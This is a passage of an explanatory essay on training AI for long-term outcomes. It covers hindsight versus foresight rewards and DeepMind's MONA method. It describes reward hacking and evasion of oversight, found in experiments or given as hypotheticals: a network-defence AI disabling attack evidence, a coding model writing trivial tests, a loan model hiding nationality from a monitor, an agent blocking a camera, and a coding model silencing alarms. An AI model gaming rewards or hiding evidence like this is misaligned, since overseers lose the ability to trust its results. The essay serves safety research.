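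Christiano has argued that some consequences, such as those that take 40 years, are too distant to train on. He proposes including the overseer's expectations in the reward, so that the overseer both predicts what an action will lead to and judges how good that would be. The overseer can still use hindsight where it's available. The developer can carry out the action and show the overseer the short-term results before asking for a score. For a code change, the overseer might see a day of real traffic and then estimate the chance of an outage over the next three months.

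The drawback is that the overseer's long-range judgment limits the model's. The overseer also still has to guess what would have resulted from an action nobody took.

### Plans that work for reasons nobody sees

When Cotra described retroactive editing, another participant in the discussion worried that it would make a model care about outcomes months away, and that this would come close to being a major danger.

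The worry comes from the way reinforcement learning normally treats a sequence of actions. It trains the model to choose each action so as to maximize

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the current step and γ determines how much later rewards count. An early action can therefore pay off by making later rewards higher, and nothing in the formula requires anyone to understand how. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that protects a computer network and gets a high reward when its owner sees no sign of an attack. The system can earn that reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have revealed them.

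An overseer who looks only at results can't tell these two strategies apart, and a longer horizon gives the model more steps in which to arrange the later evidence. Ngo thought that the pressure from long-term trial and error would be weak, since a year-long loop allows few rounds. His argument is reassuring if a company makes a few hundred edits a year, but much less so if it can train on Christiano's 10,000 year-long examples.

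### Training one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a way to remove this incentive. The method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) introduce in *MONA* trains the model on one step at a time, so that no later reward can reinforce an earlier action. To keep the model from becoming short-sighted, an overseer also scores each step for how useful it is likely to be later. The model maximizes

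r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is the overseer's approval. The overseer gives it without seeing what the action led to. The model can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

In the first experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but did badly on a better set of tests that the researchers had kept back. Training with MONA produced better code but a lower measured reward. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for passing the tests could also reinforce how the model had written them.

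The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that did better than should have been possible without nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor that checked for nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The model had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others. The model trained with MONA reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

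The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. In one run, they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still used the hidden code.

The last environment was a simple grid where an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera's view with one box and then score twice, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the MONA agent had to plan a few steps ahead for itself to do well, but within a certain range of planning lengths it still did the task without blocking the camera.

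These environments show that the problem can occur and that MONA can prevent it. They don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers designed each one to reward cheating. In the programming task, they told the model to be a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

MONA's main drawback is that it loses good plans that nobody understands. In a 2016 game of Go, the AI system AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would have given that move a low score. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer check. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could usually detect and correct cheating.

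### When approval rewards what looks good

An overseer who never sees results can be wrong in the same way every time. A reader commenting on a blog post about the method by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah asked whether the training would produce actions that look good to the overseer but accomplish nothing. Shah replied that an agent booking a restaurant might click on the wrong link because the overseer wasn't paying attention, but the overseer would then approve of going back. Shah also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each click.

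That works well for mistakes that show up on the next screen, but it doesn't help with a false claim like the one about the 8K television, which a model can make in a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent cheating within one step. Their programming model sometimes wrote code that just listed the expected answer to each test.

They nevertheless prefer foresight to hindsight for very capable systems, and propose other ways to deal with misleading answers, such as giving the overseer better tools. Whether they are right depends on which failure is more likely. Hindsight helps with a shopping chatbot, because the harm comes from what customers can't foresee and the chatbot has no influence after the sale. It is less reliable for an agent that can change the company's logs for months before anyone reads them, because the agent could have altered the evidence by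 then.

### Outcomes for the judge, approval for the model

In a middle course between the two, a company trains a judge to forecast outages from past changes and their outcomes. It then freezes the judge and uses its forecasts as the approval that trains the coding model, one change at a time. The coding model never receives a reward for an actual outcome, but the judge's approval is better informed than that of an overseer who relies on intuition.

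This can bring back the problem that MONA was meant to solve, even though it seems to give the company the advantages of both methods. If the judge learns to predict future rewards perfectly, its approval equals γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … on average, and adding r₁ gives the same quantity that ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes.

Farquhar and colleagues observed something close to this. In a variation on the loan experiment, they based approval on the loan decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading each summary. The model being trained soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this led the frozen copy to better decisions. They warn that a prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders would notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, without caring that nobody had intended the signal.

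The same thing could happen to the payment company. Suppose 1,000 past changes left the alarms alone and caused 50 outages, all recorded in the incident log. Another 200 changes also silenced a noisy alarm. They caused ten outages, but the log recorded only two. A judge trained on the log learns that silencing an alarm cuts the risk of an outage from 5 percent to 1 percent, so it gives such changes a higher score. The coding model then learns to silence alarms. A human overseer using foresight would probably have objected, because turning off an alarm doesn't make a payment system more reliable.

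The company can reduce this danger by taking outcomes from a source that the coding model can't affect, such as the bank's count of failed payments. By the bank's count, both kinds of change fail 5 percent of the time. The company can also have the judge give a reason for each score, and have a person who hasn't seen the outcomes reject reasons that make no sense. This check gives up some performance, because people often rely on things that work for reasons they can't explain. Christiano considers that a serious drawback, since developers who accept it may fall behind those who don't.

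The company also has to keep some outcomes out of the judge's training so that it can score the judge on them. Like the store with its world model, it has to score the judge again after training the coding model. Suppose the judge's average forecast of an outage and the real rate both start at 2 percent. If the forecast falls to 0.5 percent during that training but the real rate falls only to 1.8 percent, most of the apparent improvement is the judge's error.

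Each time the company retrains the judge on new failures, the coding model's own results shape the approval that model receives. After enough rounds, the company is training the coding model on outcomes after all. Before adding the new cases, engineers should read the changes that the judge overrated and find out why.
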